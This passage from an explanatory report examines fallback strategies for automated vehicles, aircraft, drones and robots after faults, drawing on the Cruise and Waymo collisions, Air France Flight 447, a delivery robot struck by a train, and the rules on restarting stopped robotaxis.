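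A few weeks after the failure, the Chinese government suspended new permits for automated vehicles nationwide, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026). Some people in outlying parts of Wuhan could book rides again from August. In late November, Apollo Go was still running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

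### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The Wuhan cars stayed in traffic when they should probably have moved aside. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi did the reverse. It belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had no one inside. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its handling of the crash, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct it. Their reports, published in January 2024, and Cruise's recall filing of November 2023 give this sequence:

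1. The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was on the crossing ahead of them.
2. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.
3. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her at a little under 20 mph and ran over her.
4. It came to a stop with her underneath.
5. Its software registered a collision but misjudged it as an impact on the side of the car. For a side impact, the programmed response was to pull over out of the traffic.
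6. The car drove towards the kerb at up to about 7 mph and dragged her along. It went 20 feet, a distance that Gioino also gives, and stopped with her still underneath.

She survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over is sensible after a side impact, because staying in the lane invites a second collision, but it is a terrible response if a person is under the car. The collision data could apparently be read either way, and the software acted on one reading. The ambiguity was especially dangerous because the two readings called for opposite actions.

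The car also had evidence that should have made it pause. It had tracked a pedestrian directly ahead until moments before the impact, then stopped tracking her. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a camera on the side of the car from the impact until the final stop. According to Exponent, the software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them as part of a person. A trigger based on the pedestrian's unexplained disappearance would have given the car reason to stay still, even if the software did not recognise her legs.

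Drawing on these reports, Philip Koopman argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that after a collision a car needs an accurate picture of its surroundings before it acts, and that Cruise's car did not have one. He considers the car's automated response too aggressive because it made a bad situation worse. He also argues that a strategy built around reaching an MRC is inadequate in complex situations like this one, and that robotaxis should recognise and respond to accidents happening next to them.

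The objection to relying on the MRC seems right about how Cruise applied it. Cruise's software ranked stopping at the kerb above stopping in the traffic lane, as nearly every ranking would, but did not account for the chance that moving there would injure someone. It therefore treated M in the formula as small when it was very large. BSI's combined assessment of manoeuvre and stopping place would in principle include that danger, but only if the software assigned a realistic probability to a person being under the car.

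Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after certain kinds of collision. There is little doubt that staying still would have spared the woman some harm, but it is unclear how much, because the published reports do not distinguish the injuries caused by the two impacts from those caused by the dragging.

### The collision in Santa Monica

An empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was passing a queue of vehicles at 17 mph, where the speed limit was 25 mph. The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue and ran into the road between it and the large Chevrolet in front.

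The Waymo car braked but still hit her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb on the far side of the road. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb further up the street, where it stayed until the police arrived. The girl reported minor injuries.

The order of events matters here. The car stopped where it was and moved aside only after a person had become involved. By then the child had also walked away in front of several cameras, which was direct evidence that she was no longer near the wheels. The car blocked a lane outside a school for a while, but this was probably a small drawback on a street with slow traffic.

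This case was easier than the Cruise crash because it happened in daylight and the child was on her feet within moments. The NTSB has not published how long the car waited, what the agent checked before moving it, or whether the software would have kept the car stopped if no agent had responded. Waymo's car followed a good sequence in this collision, but that does not establish that its cars would do the same with somebody trapped underneath.

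### When moving aside needs evidence

A car that has not collided with anything needs the same evidence to move to the shoulder as it would for an ordinary lane change. Its sensors must show that the next lane and the shoulder are clear and that nobody is approaching too fast from behind. The space immediately around and beneath the car is rarely in doubt, because the car was driving through it a moment ago. Most of the Wuhan cars were presumably in this position, and if their sensors were working, the usual checks would have been enough.

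A collision changes this, because the car may now have somebody in the one place its sensors cover worst. The lack of a detection there is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of them. There is a 20% chance that they are under the car or against it, and the sensors would detect a person there only half the time. If the sensors detect nobody, Bayes' rule gives

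P(person there | no detection) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11.

The danger has fallen from 20% to 11%, which is nowhere near enough. If the car moves with someone underneath, let the loss be 1,000 units. It is already standing in the lane, so staying for another ten minutes costs 10 units. Moving to the shoulder costs 3.5 units for the manoeuvre and the wait there, plus 1,000 times the chance that somebody is trapped. Moving is therefore better only if that chance is below

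(10 − 3.5) / 1,000 = 0.65%.

A remote agent can help by rewinding the video and checking every camera. If the agent would notice a trapped person 95% of the time and sees nobody, the chance that someone is trapped falls from 20% to about 1.2%. That is still too high, and the agent may also be unable to see under the car. The car should wait until somebody on the street has looked, or until a camera has shown the pedestrian moving clear of the car, as in Santa Monica. A sensor facing the ground under the car, such as a camera, could provide the same evidence sooner.

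The required evidence also depends on where the car has stopped. On a fast, dark road, each minute in the lane might count as 10 units instead of 1, so ten more minutes would count as 100. The car could then move once the chance of trapping someone was below about 9.7%. The agent's check would justify pulling over, but the car's own failure to detect anybody would not, because it leaves that chance at 11%.

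Designers can program the car to stay still by default after it hits a person or anything it cannot identify, until it can account for what it hit. The software's classification of the collision alone should not override this default, since a wrong classification is what led the Cruise car to move. The rule will sometimes leave a car stopped in the lane after it has hit a cardboard box, but an agent can usually release it within a minute or so.

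## Fallbacks where standing still is not safe

A car that stays where it is after a collision may block a lane, but it remains stable. An airliner has to keep moving to stay in the air, a two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance, and a delivery robot can break down on a railway line. Their designers need a fallback other than standing still. On airliners, that fallback has long been to hand control to the pilots.

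### The loss of Air France Flight 447

An aircraft measures its airspeed with pitot probes, which are small forward-facing tubes. An Airbus A330 has three, so its computers can compare the readings. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals probably blocked its probes. The readings dropped and no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft crashed less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board, although its engines and control surfaces had worked throughout.

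The BEA, France's air accident investigator, recovered the flight recorders from the sea floor 23 months after the accident and reconstructed the flight in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The captain had left to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, so two copilots were in the cockpit.

| Time since disconnection | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The less experienced copilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
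| 11 seconds | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning starts. The pilot applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| About 1 minute | The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is back at 35,000 feet and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
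| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The climb used up the speed that kept the aircraft flying. At about 240 metres per second, with thrust exactly balancing drag, a climb of 3,000 feet (914 metres) would reduce the speed to

√(240² − 2 × 9.81 × 914) ≈ 199 metres per second,

a loss of 17%. The displayed airspeed fell by more than that, from about 275 knots to 185, partly because drag increased and the engines were at first giving less thrust than level flight required. The aircraft then stalled, which means that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but this pilot mostly held it up.

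### What the copilots could see and hear

The copilots could learn from the alarm and the messages on their screens that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off and that the flight controls had switched to a mode with fewer protections. Unlike the normal mode, this mode had no software protection to prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft.

Several computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but each computer's messages described only the effects on its own functions, not the cause. The copilots therefore had to work out for themselves that they had lost airspeed data. One of them said so within seconds, but neither called for the procedure that covers it.

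Some of the other indications made things worse. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times, and at times indicated a climb when it returned. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have masked the stall warning.

The stall warning stopped when the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, because the software then treated the readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid. Lowering the nose, which was the correct action, made those readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice the pilot responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

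The pilot may also have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. The BEA suggests that he could have taken the wind noise, the shaking and a display that indicated acceleration as signs of excessive speed. If so, his two interpretations called for opposite actions, and his inputs were a mixture of both. This is the investigators' inference, since the recorders captured only what he did and said.

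### Thirteen similar flights

The aircraft did have a safe fallback. In a simulation, the investigators found that if the pilot had left his control stick alone, the aircraft would gradually have rolled to the left, but its height and nose angle would have changed little. Pilots can also fly without airspeed readings by setting a nose angle and thrust known to keep the aircraft level. Barthe (2007) described the tables for this in Airbus's safety magazine a year and a half before the crash.

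The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time and the stall warning sounded in nine cases, but every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. The longest continuous loss of a valid speed reading was three minutes and 20 seconds. The crews mostly kept the aircraft steady or descended.

Handing over to the pilots therefore usually worked, but perhaps not for the reason its designers expected. The investigators found no sign that any of the 13 crews had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four crews had not identified the problem correctly. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had counted the procedure's existence as protection, and as long as no aircraft strayed far from its path, they did not notice that crews weren't using it.

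These pilots were also already at the controls, unlike many drivers in the takeover experiments. They were awake and trained, but that wasn't enough when the handover came with so little explanation.

### Training and design since the crash

Air France fitted a newer model of probe to its first aircraft two days before the crash and finished replacing the old ones by 11 June 2009. That summer it gave its crews an extra simulator session on unreliable airspeed, including flying at high altitude with reduced protections and approaching a stall. Neither copilot on the crashed aircraft had practised manual flying at high altitude. The BEA also wanted training to include surprise, because pilots in a simulator usually know which failure is coming.

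In December 2010, the European regulator EASA told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the speed readings had been plausible for 30 seconds. In two of the 13 earlier flights, an autopilot had come back on while two speed readings agreed but were wrong. Agreement between sensors is weak evidence that they are right when the same ice can affect both, just as heavy snow can affect both a camera and a lidar.

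Changes to the aircraft took much longer. Upgrades for unreliable airspeed on the A320, A330 and A380 were still in development when Airbus published *Airspeed indication and autopilot enhancing the systems* (2018). The company describes the later system in *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025). If all the pitot probes give wrong readings, the system calculates a backup speed from other sensors, based mainly on the wings' angle to the air, the load on the aircraft, its weight and its configuration. It can also check a single remaining speed source, so the autopilot can keep working with one source, whereas it previously needed two that agreed.

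The previous backup display worked only below 25,000 feet, so it would not have helped at the height where Flight 447 lost its airspeed readings. The new one works at all altitudes. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard Leaflet 2026 issue 1* (2026) lists 31% for the A320 and 11% for the A330, apparently the share of aircraft with the upgrade. *A330 A340 Digest of available enhancements V12* (2026) lists a visual stall message, which the A330 lacked in 2009, as an available upgrade.

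Crews could still miss a loss of airspeed data in other phases of flight. The Australian investigator ATSB (2022) found that the A330 gave no audible alert if two or more airspeed sources failed during take-off. Airbus has since developed one.

A Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in May 2026, overturning their acquittal three years earlier. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal. The verdict reverses the pattern of blame that Elish describes. It also goes further than the BEA, which lists the pilots' inputs among the causes but does not apportion blame.

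### Drones that lose contact with their operator

A drone can lose its radio link when a building blocks the signal or another transmitter interferes with it. After a few seconds without contact, the software starts a *lost-link procedure* chosen before the flight. The usual options are to hover, return to the take-off point or land. Many drones hover briefly in case the link comes back, then fly home.

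A drone needs reliable position data to hover in place. In December 2019, a survey drone over Wallsend in north-east England developed a fault in its satellite and compass data and switched to a mode in which the pilot had to hold its position manually. It drifted with the wind, hit the roof of a house and fell into a garden. If a drone also lost its control link, it would drift in the same way and nobody could steer it.

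Returning home requires enough power for the journey. American border officials lost a large Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006, in an accident that the NTSB investigated. When one control console froze, the pilot switched to another, where a lever was set to cut off the fuel, and the engine stopped. He could see that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, so he turned off the ground transmitter to start the lost-link procedure. The drone was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set route until someone regained contact, but it could not climb without an engine and crashed.

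Landing uses the least energy, but the drone may not be able to tell what is below it. In September 2022, a delivery drone from Wing, a sister company of Google, made what Wing called a precautionary landing in Logan, near Brisbane. It came down on an overhead power line, and about 2,000 customers lost electricity. The drone may not have lost its link, but a lost-link landing carries the same danger.

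The options also compete for the same battery. Suppose a drone loses its link 3 kilometres from home with 12 minutes of power left, of which it must keep one for landing. It flies at 15 metres per second. If w is the headwind, the time it can afford to hover is

12 − 1 − 3,000 / (60 × (15 − w)) minutes.

In still air that allows about 7 minutes 40 seconds of hovering, but in a headwind of 10 metres per second it allows only 1 minute. In that headwind, a drone with a fixed rule to hover for 5 minutes would come down about 1.2 kilometres short of home. The software needs to recalculate the limit using the wind the drone meets in flight.

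### Cutting the power to a machine that balances

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways for factory machines to stop, called *stop categories*.

| Category | What the machine does | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to its motors at once | Off |
| 1 | Brakes under power, then cuts it | Off |
| 2 | Brakes under power and holds its position | On |

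An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the motors off. That suits a robot arm bolted to the floor, because springs clamp the brakes onto its joints whenever the arm loses power, holding it in place.

A walking robot has no such resting position while it is upright. If its joints are free to move, it folds up when the motors lose power. Brakes on the joints would keep it rigid, but a rigid robot can still topple. With its centre of mass at a height h above its feet, it behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum, and a small lean θ₀ beyond the balance point grows as

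θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If h is 1 metre, a lean of 1 degree becomes about 11 degrees after one second. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres releases about 550 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight that falls from more than 5 metres. Someone who presses the emergency stop because the robot is too close may be standing where it lands.

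A category 1 stop can avoid this if the robot first crouches or sits down. Developers using Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot can either cut its power immediately or have it settle before the power goes off. But settling takes time and requires working motors, sensors and balance software. If the robot is crushing someone's hand, another second of movement may worsen the injury, but cutting the power might drop the robot's weight on them.

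A Category 2 stop keeps the robot standing only while the battery and the balance software work. It is a reasonable response when the robot doesn't recognise an object in front of it, but a poor one when the fault is in the sensors it uses to balance. A designer therefore needs to match the stop to the fault, and may need a lighter robot or a wider exclusion zone for faults where the robot can't lower itself under control.

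### Standards for balancing robots in 2026

The existing industrial standards don't fill this gap. According to BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around. ISO (2025) has updated the industrial robot standard, but the new version covers the robot as an incomplete machine for workplaces and does not apply where the public has access. A separate ISO draft for other mobile industrial robots also excludes balancing ones.

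ISO 25785-1 is the planned standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". It was a working draft in ISO's listing of June 2025 and a committee draft a year later, with several stages left before publication. DIN, the German standards body, gives January 2026 as the start of work on a European version.

Even the finished text will cover only workplaces that keep the public out. A second part will deal with how companies install and use the robots. A humanoid in a shop or a home will come under other rules, such as ISO 13482 for service robots.

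### The delivery robot on the railway line

A wheeled delivery robot usually stays upright when it loses power, and on a wide pavement it is then mostly a nuisance. On 15 January 2026, a Coco delivery robot stopped on a level crossing in Miami, and a Brightline passenger train destroyed it. Guillermo Dapelo, who filmed the collision, said the robot had been stuck for about 15 minutes, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026). Local 10's *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (2026) reports that rail traffic stopped temporarily, but places the collision in Fort Lauderdale on 16 January.

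Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure". Its vice president Carl Hansen said people monitor the robots in real time and that the robots had crossed the same tracks several times a day, Futurism's *On the Rails* reports. Dapelo said a delivery driver had also contacted the company about the robot minutes before the train came, according to Fox Business' *SEE IT*. If both accounts are right, Coco had two ways to learn of the problem, but nobody moved the robot in time. It isn't public whether the company called the railway.

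People monitoring a robot remotely can't move it if its wheels have failed. They needed either somebody nearby to drag it clear or a direct way to warn the railway to stop the train. American level crossings normally have a sign with an emergency number for this purpose, and an operator could store the number for every crossing on its routes.

The risk to a robot stopped on a railway crossing is close to zero until a train approaches, and then a collision is almost certain. The formula for road stops doesn't fit this case because it uses a constant risk per minute. It makes more sense to plan for a stop before the robot enters the crossing. At the edge, the robot can test its motors and battery, check that the far side is clear, and take a longer route if either check fails. It could still break down suddenly halfway across, so the operator might avoid busy crossings altogether.

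The collision caused no reported injuries, but a heavier robot could damage a train. Two weeks later, Florida congressman Jimmy Patronis wrote to the head of the NTSB about such risks, as Lassen (2026) reports in *Congressman wants answers on train-vs.-delivery-robot incident*.

In all these cases, a fallback needs a state that the machine can reach with the functions it still has and can hold until help arrives. Flight 447 could have flown level for hours at a known nose angle and thrust, but the crew had to recognise that they needed to do this. The Predator no longer had such a state once its engine stopped. The Coco robot could stand still safely only until the next train was due.

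## Getting a stopped vehicle moving again

Under UN Regulation 157, a lane keeping system switches off once the car is at a standstill, and a person, usually the driver, then has to move the car manually. A car with nobody in the driver's seat needs another way to get moving again, but most rules on minimal-risk manoeuvres (MRMs) don't cover what happens after the stop.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examined how European, German, Swiss and American rules and the main safety standards cover what happens after a vehicle stops. They found some detailed training requirements for the people who help stranded cars, but no detailed procedure for leaving the minimal-risk condition (MRC). They considered only privately owned cars, which have no depot or roadside crew of their own.

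### Why the reason for the stop matters

Kröger and Brettin list 27 reasons why a car might perform an MRM, in three groups. Some are failures or changes within the car's operational design domain (ODD), such as a collision, a dead power supply, a lost radio link or sudden ice. Others arise at the edge of the ODD, for instance when the sensors no longer supply reliable information. The rest are things the designers did not plan for, including unexpected behaviour by passengers.

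How to get a stopped car moving again depends largely on why it stopped. If it stopped because of fog, it can wait, since the fog may clear within the hour. If its power supply failed, it needs a breakdown lorry. If its sensor data left the situation unclear, it may need only an answer from someone who can see more.

A remote operator has to find out why the car stopped before deciding anything else. They also have to check on the passengers, judge the traffic and plan a way back into it. Most of the information comes from the car, whose sensors may have failed. If the car can't send reliable data, the operator has to get it elsewhere, for example from a technical service.

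Kröger and Brettin expect operators to make mistakes when they help a stopped vehicle, though fewer as they gain experience. An operator may have little to do for hours and then suddenly have to understand an unfamiliar situation, perhaps while looking after several other cars. Citing Bainbridge, Kröger and Brettin call this arrangement paradoxical.

### Who has to approve the restart

The table compares the rules as Kröger and Brettin describe them.

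| Rule | Before the car leaves the MRC | If the car cannot work out how to leave |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause is gone | The manufacturer's manual has to cover it |
| German ordinance | A technical supervisor checks the manoeuvres the car proposes and accepts one | The supervisor suggests another manoeuvre, which the automated driving system (ADS) must accept |
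| Swiss ordinance | An operator checks the car's proposals in the same way | Only a person on site may move the car |
| ISO 23793-1 | A person always has to interact with the system | No detailed procedure |

The EU regulation appears to let a car restart based on its own checks alone, while the ISO standard always requires a person. The difference matters most when a fault is intermittent. A loose connector may fail on a rough road but work while the car is parked, so the car would pass its self-check and then stop again a kilometre later. An operator who can see that the car has stopped twice that morning would have reason to keep it where it is.

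A car in Germany that pulled onto the shoulder in heavy rain might, once the rain stops, propose waiting for a gap and rejoining the right-hand lane. A remote *technical supervisor* looks at pictures from the car and accepts the proposal or chooses another. If the car has no proposal, it can request one from the supervisor, and the ADS checks it. These checks make a mistake by either the supervisor or the software less likely to endanger the car, but if the software wrongly rejects every suggestion, the car stays where it is unless someone deactivates the ADS.

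Kröger and Brettin write that under the Swiss rule, only "a remote driver present on site" could move such a car. It is unclear whether this person sits in the car or steers it from beside the road. Either way, somebody has to travel to the car, so getting it moving again will usually take much longer than in Germany.

The EU's requirement that the cause of a stop be gone before the car moves again is also hard to apply to a car that pulled over at a dark traffic light because no agent answered its query. If the manufacturer treats the dark light as the cause, the car must wait until the power returns. If the cause is the lack of an explanation for the dark light, the car can move again once an agent answers. The second interpretation makes more sense, because the car can safely take its turn at a dark light once an agent confirms that the power is out.

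Partial failures are even harder to deal with. A car that has lost one of its two power supplies may drive as well as before, but it has no backup if the other fails. The fault that made it stop is still there, yet a short drive to a garage may be safer than hours on the shoulder. Kröger and Brettin found no guidance on such cases in the rules.

A group of up to eight experts explored such cases with *scenario trees*. Starting from one reason for a stop, they asked yes-or-no questions about what could happen next and followed each answer to its end. They did this for five of the reasons, in two sessions. Many branches ended with the car returning temporarily to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective automated driving system. In some others, the car would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or outside the conditions it was designed for, so no operator would have had a stranded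 car to deal with. The trees don't include probabilities, so they don't show how often each outcome would occur.

### A stop in a motorway lane

Kröger and Brettin also discuss a car that has stopped in a motorway lane. The operator's decisions run roughly as follows:

1. If the car reached the limit of its ODD or met something unexpected, the operator checks immediately whether it can continue the trip.
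2. If a part has failed, the operator checks whether the car can limp to the hard shoulder, which means driving there with reduced capabilities.
3. Once the car is on the shoulder, the operator decides whether to leave it there, have it limp to the next exit or parking area, or return it to traffic.

Moving a faulty vehicle to the shoulder can increase the danger. The operator may lose the connection halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane, or other drivers may not expect the stopped car to start moving.

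The invented figures from the comparison of stopping places help to weigh these dangers. A minute in the lane costs 1 unit, a minute on the shoulder costs 0.05, and the move between them costs 3. If a breakdown lorry is 30 minutes away, staying in the lane costs 30 units and limping to the shoulder costs 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. But if the attempt fails and leaves the car across two lanes, each minute there might cost 4 units, for a total of 123. With p as the chance of failure, limping is better when

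4.5(1 − p) + 123p < 30, so p < 21.5%.

If the lorry is only five minutes away, the same calculation gives a limit of about 9%. The operator therefore needs an estimate of when the lorry will arrive as well as a diagnosis of the fault.

A car on the shoulder may be better off staying there even after the original problem has gone. To pull out from a standstill and accelerate to the speed of the traffic, v, without making the next driver brake, the car needs a gap behind it of at least

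v² / 2a,

where a is its acceleration. At 2 m/s², that is about 193 metres in traffic moving at 100 km/h, but only 48 metres at 50 km/h. The car can shorten the gap it needs by building up speed on the shoulder, provided the shoulder is clear. Kröger and Brettin accordingly consider a return to motorway traffic riskier than a return to an urban or rural road, and they would let an operator leave a working car on the shoulder for that reason.

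Sometimes both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk. For example, a car with damaged steering on a long bridge with no shoulder may be in danger if it stays and may endanger others if it moves. Kröger and Brettin suggest that manufacturers should perhaps exclude a place from the ODD if an MRM there would leave the car in an unacceptable position, even if the car can normally drive through it. This would spare the operator this choice, but it could close many useful roads to automated cars.

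### Driving a stranded car from a distance

If the ADS can't move the car, a person might be able to drive it remotely. Here too, Brettin and colleagues would allow this only if the car has a dedicated on-board system that can stop it without the remote connection. A manufacturer can't guarantee that connection, because it depends on mobile phone masts and on how many other people are using the network.

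They argue that the usual justification for remote driving is self-defeating, because a remote driver is largely unnecessary where the ADS works, and the ADS can't serve as the backup where it doesn't. They also acknowledge that the dedicated stopping system would be Level 4, since it has no human to fall back on. A company that turns to remote driving because Level 4 is too hard would still have to solve part of the same problem.

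In their example, a car's ADS can drive on a motorway with an 80 km/h limit in dry weather but not in rain. A remote driver can drive the car there in rain, and the stopping system still works. Neither can cope with snow. An authority might therefore permit the car there in summer but not in winter. By the same reasoning, a remote driver could rescue a car that had stopped because of rain, but one that had stopped in snow would need someone on site.

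BSI's guide to remote operation, as quoted by Brettin and colleagues, requires vehicles to be able to perform a safe MRM by themselves when the remote link fails. It also warns that stopping in a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. A German regulation of July 2025 permits remotely driven vehicles and requires them to have an MRM function, but does not specify how it should work.

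The limit seems less severe for a car that only has to creep to the kerb. A car braking at 4 m/s² needs about 62 metres to stop from 80 km/h, 2.5 metres from 10 mph and 10 centimetres from 2 mph. If the link fails during such a move, the car stops almost where it was, although that could be halfway across a lane. A slower move also leaves the car exposed for longer. Moving 30 metres takes about 34 seconds at 2 mph, the speed of Waymo's tool for moving stopped cars, and just under seven seconds at 10 mph, Tesla's limit. Reaching an exit two kilometres away at 2 mph would take 37 minutes.

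Brettin and colleagues leave open whether a remote driver might exceed these limits to save someone in imminent danger.

### The officer who drove the robotaxi away

In August 2025, a fire near Redwood City, south of San Francisco, disrupted traffic on Interstate 280. A Waymo car carrying a passenger got stuck trying to get around stopped vehicles. The highway patrol had turned the other drivers around, but a Waymo employee said "our car is not able to turn around", according to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*. Remote assistance could not free the car, and the employee wanted officers to drive it away and arrange transport for the passenger.

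About 30 minutes after the call, an officer drove the car to a car park, where a Waymo worker took charge of it, according to Blasting News' *Waymo, robotaxi in panne* (2026).

The car evidently still worked, since the officer could drive it, but it had no way to carry out an unusual manoeuvre that every human driver on the road had just managed. A remote driver might have done the same job sooner, but losing the connection while turning around on a freeway would be dangerous.

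By March 2026, TechCrunch had identified at least six cases in which police officers or firefighters took control of Waymo cars and moved them out of traffic during emergencies. Waymo declined to give its own figures, so the true number may be much higher, and nobody outside the company can calculate a rate. One case involved the car that blocked an ambulance after the shooting in Austin. Axios reports that the officer, who was in contact with Waymo, needed nearly a minute to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a garage.

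San Francisco officials objected to this practice at the hearing on 2 March 2026. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's head of emergency management, testified that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waymo's Sam Cooper said the company had helped train 1,000 of the city's responders, and supervisor Bilal Mahmood replied that this sounded like training them to do roadside assistance better.

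Waymo replied in a statement to the news site SFGATE that responders had asked for a way to disengage and move its cars. It said it did not want responders moving its cars to become the default, and that the cars should move out of the way by themselves where they can. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives accepted at the hearing that responders should concentrate on emergencies.

First responders seem to have done a small part of the work of retrieving stopped cars during the December blackout. Of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, first responders directly removed at least two. But Carroll counted at least four junctions where police had to help, sometimes by calling Waymo or a tow truck, which also takes an officer away from other work. Removing the option for officers to move cars manually would not help the city, since an officer standing next to a stuck car can usually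 move it sooner than anyone else.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told the Los Angeles Times that a company has less reason to solve a problem itself when someone else is there to deal with it (*Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*, 2026).

### Roadside crews and sleeping passengers

Waymo has a roadside team. On an undated help page, Waymo tells passengers that if a car can't continue, the team will arrive "within a few minutes" and drive them to their destination. The company has not disclosed the team's size or how it will grow to serve the roughly 20 more cities where Waymo plans to operate.

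It also pays towing firms, which receive jobs through an app called Honk. Often the car is stuck only because a passenger left a door slightly open, and it will not leave until the door is shut. Contractors get $20 or more to close a door and $60 to $80 for a tow, according to Jacobs in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20*. One Los Angeles operator said finding the car could take between ten minutes and an hour. For a car stopped in a traffic lane, the search could take up most of the time needed to get it moving again.

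Some cars can't leave because it is unclear whether the passenger is asleep or seriously ill. If a passenger doesn't wake at the end of a trip, a taxi driver would usually find out by shaking their shoulder. A remote assistant talks through the speakers and looks through the interior cameras, but the pictures may not show what is wrong. Company protocols often require a call to 911. The Los Angeles Times reports that Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and that only about 3% of them ended with a trip to hospital.

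States have started to regulate the response. New Texas rules require operators to have licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* reports that California rules in force since 1 July 2026 give companies 30 seconds to respond to a call from emergency services and two minutes to get their cars out of an area that officials have closed. Two minutes may be enough for a car that can still drive itself, but it gives a roadside crew very little time to reach one that can't, so a police officer may still have to move it.

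## Judging whether the risk fell or moved to someone else

A police officer who has to drive a stuck robotaxi out of the road takes on part of the burden of a stop meant to keep other people safe. To judge whether such a stop reduced the risk, an outsider has to compare the harm it prevented with the harm it caused, and find out who benefited and who was left worse off.

Manufacturers rely on the minimal-risk condition (MRC) in the *safety case*, the documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the road. In *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) explain that a manufacturer can limit this argument to the operational design domain (ODD) only if the vehicle has strategies for staying inside it. Reaching an MRC is one such strategy. The researchers also argue for a hierarchy of MRCs, since a system can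 degrade in many ways.

If stopping is a planned part of how a vehicle operates, an assessor has to judge its stops together, by how often they happen, how dangerous the vehicle's position is, and how soon somebody resolves the problem. An hour-long stop in a motorway lane might be tolerable if it happened once in ten million miles, but a car that stopped on a residential street every day would have to move on much sooner.

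### An account for each fallback

These factors fit into one account for each fallback:

net benefit = qH − (M + rt) − dt

Here q is the share of alarms that are real, and H is the harm the fallback avoids when an alarm is real. As in the comparison of stopping places, M is the risk of the manoeuvre and r is the crash risk per minute during the t minutes the car stands still. The new term, d, is the harm per minute to people the car delays, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.

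In the earlier example with invented numbers, about 9% of alarms were real. If stopping for a real alarm avoids 100 units of harm, stopping for every alarm avoids an average of 9 units per alarm. A stop in the traffic lane also adds 0.5 units of harm for the manoeuvre and 1 unit for every minute the vehicle stays there. Before counting any delay to others, a 2-minute stop therefore reduces harm by an average of 6.5 units (9 − 2.5), while a 15-minute stop increases it by 6.5 units (15.5 − 9). The harm avoided and the harm added are equal at 8.5 minutes.

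On an ordinary street, delays might add 0.5 units a minute, which lowers that limit to 5.7 minutes. If an ambulance is stuck behind the car, delays might add 20 units a minute, which lowers it to 24 seconds.

The total also hides who gains and who loses. A five-minute stop on the ordinary street might affect people as follows:

| People affected | Harm avoided | Crash risk from the stop | Harm from delay | Balance |
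|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Passengers | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Pedestrians and cross traffic ahead | 5 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Drivers and cyclists behind | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| People waiting for an ambulance or bus | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
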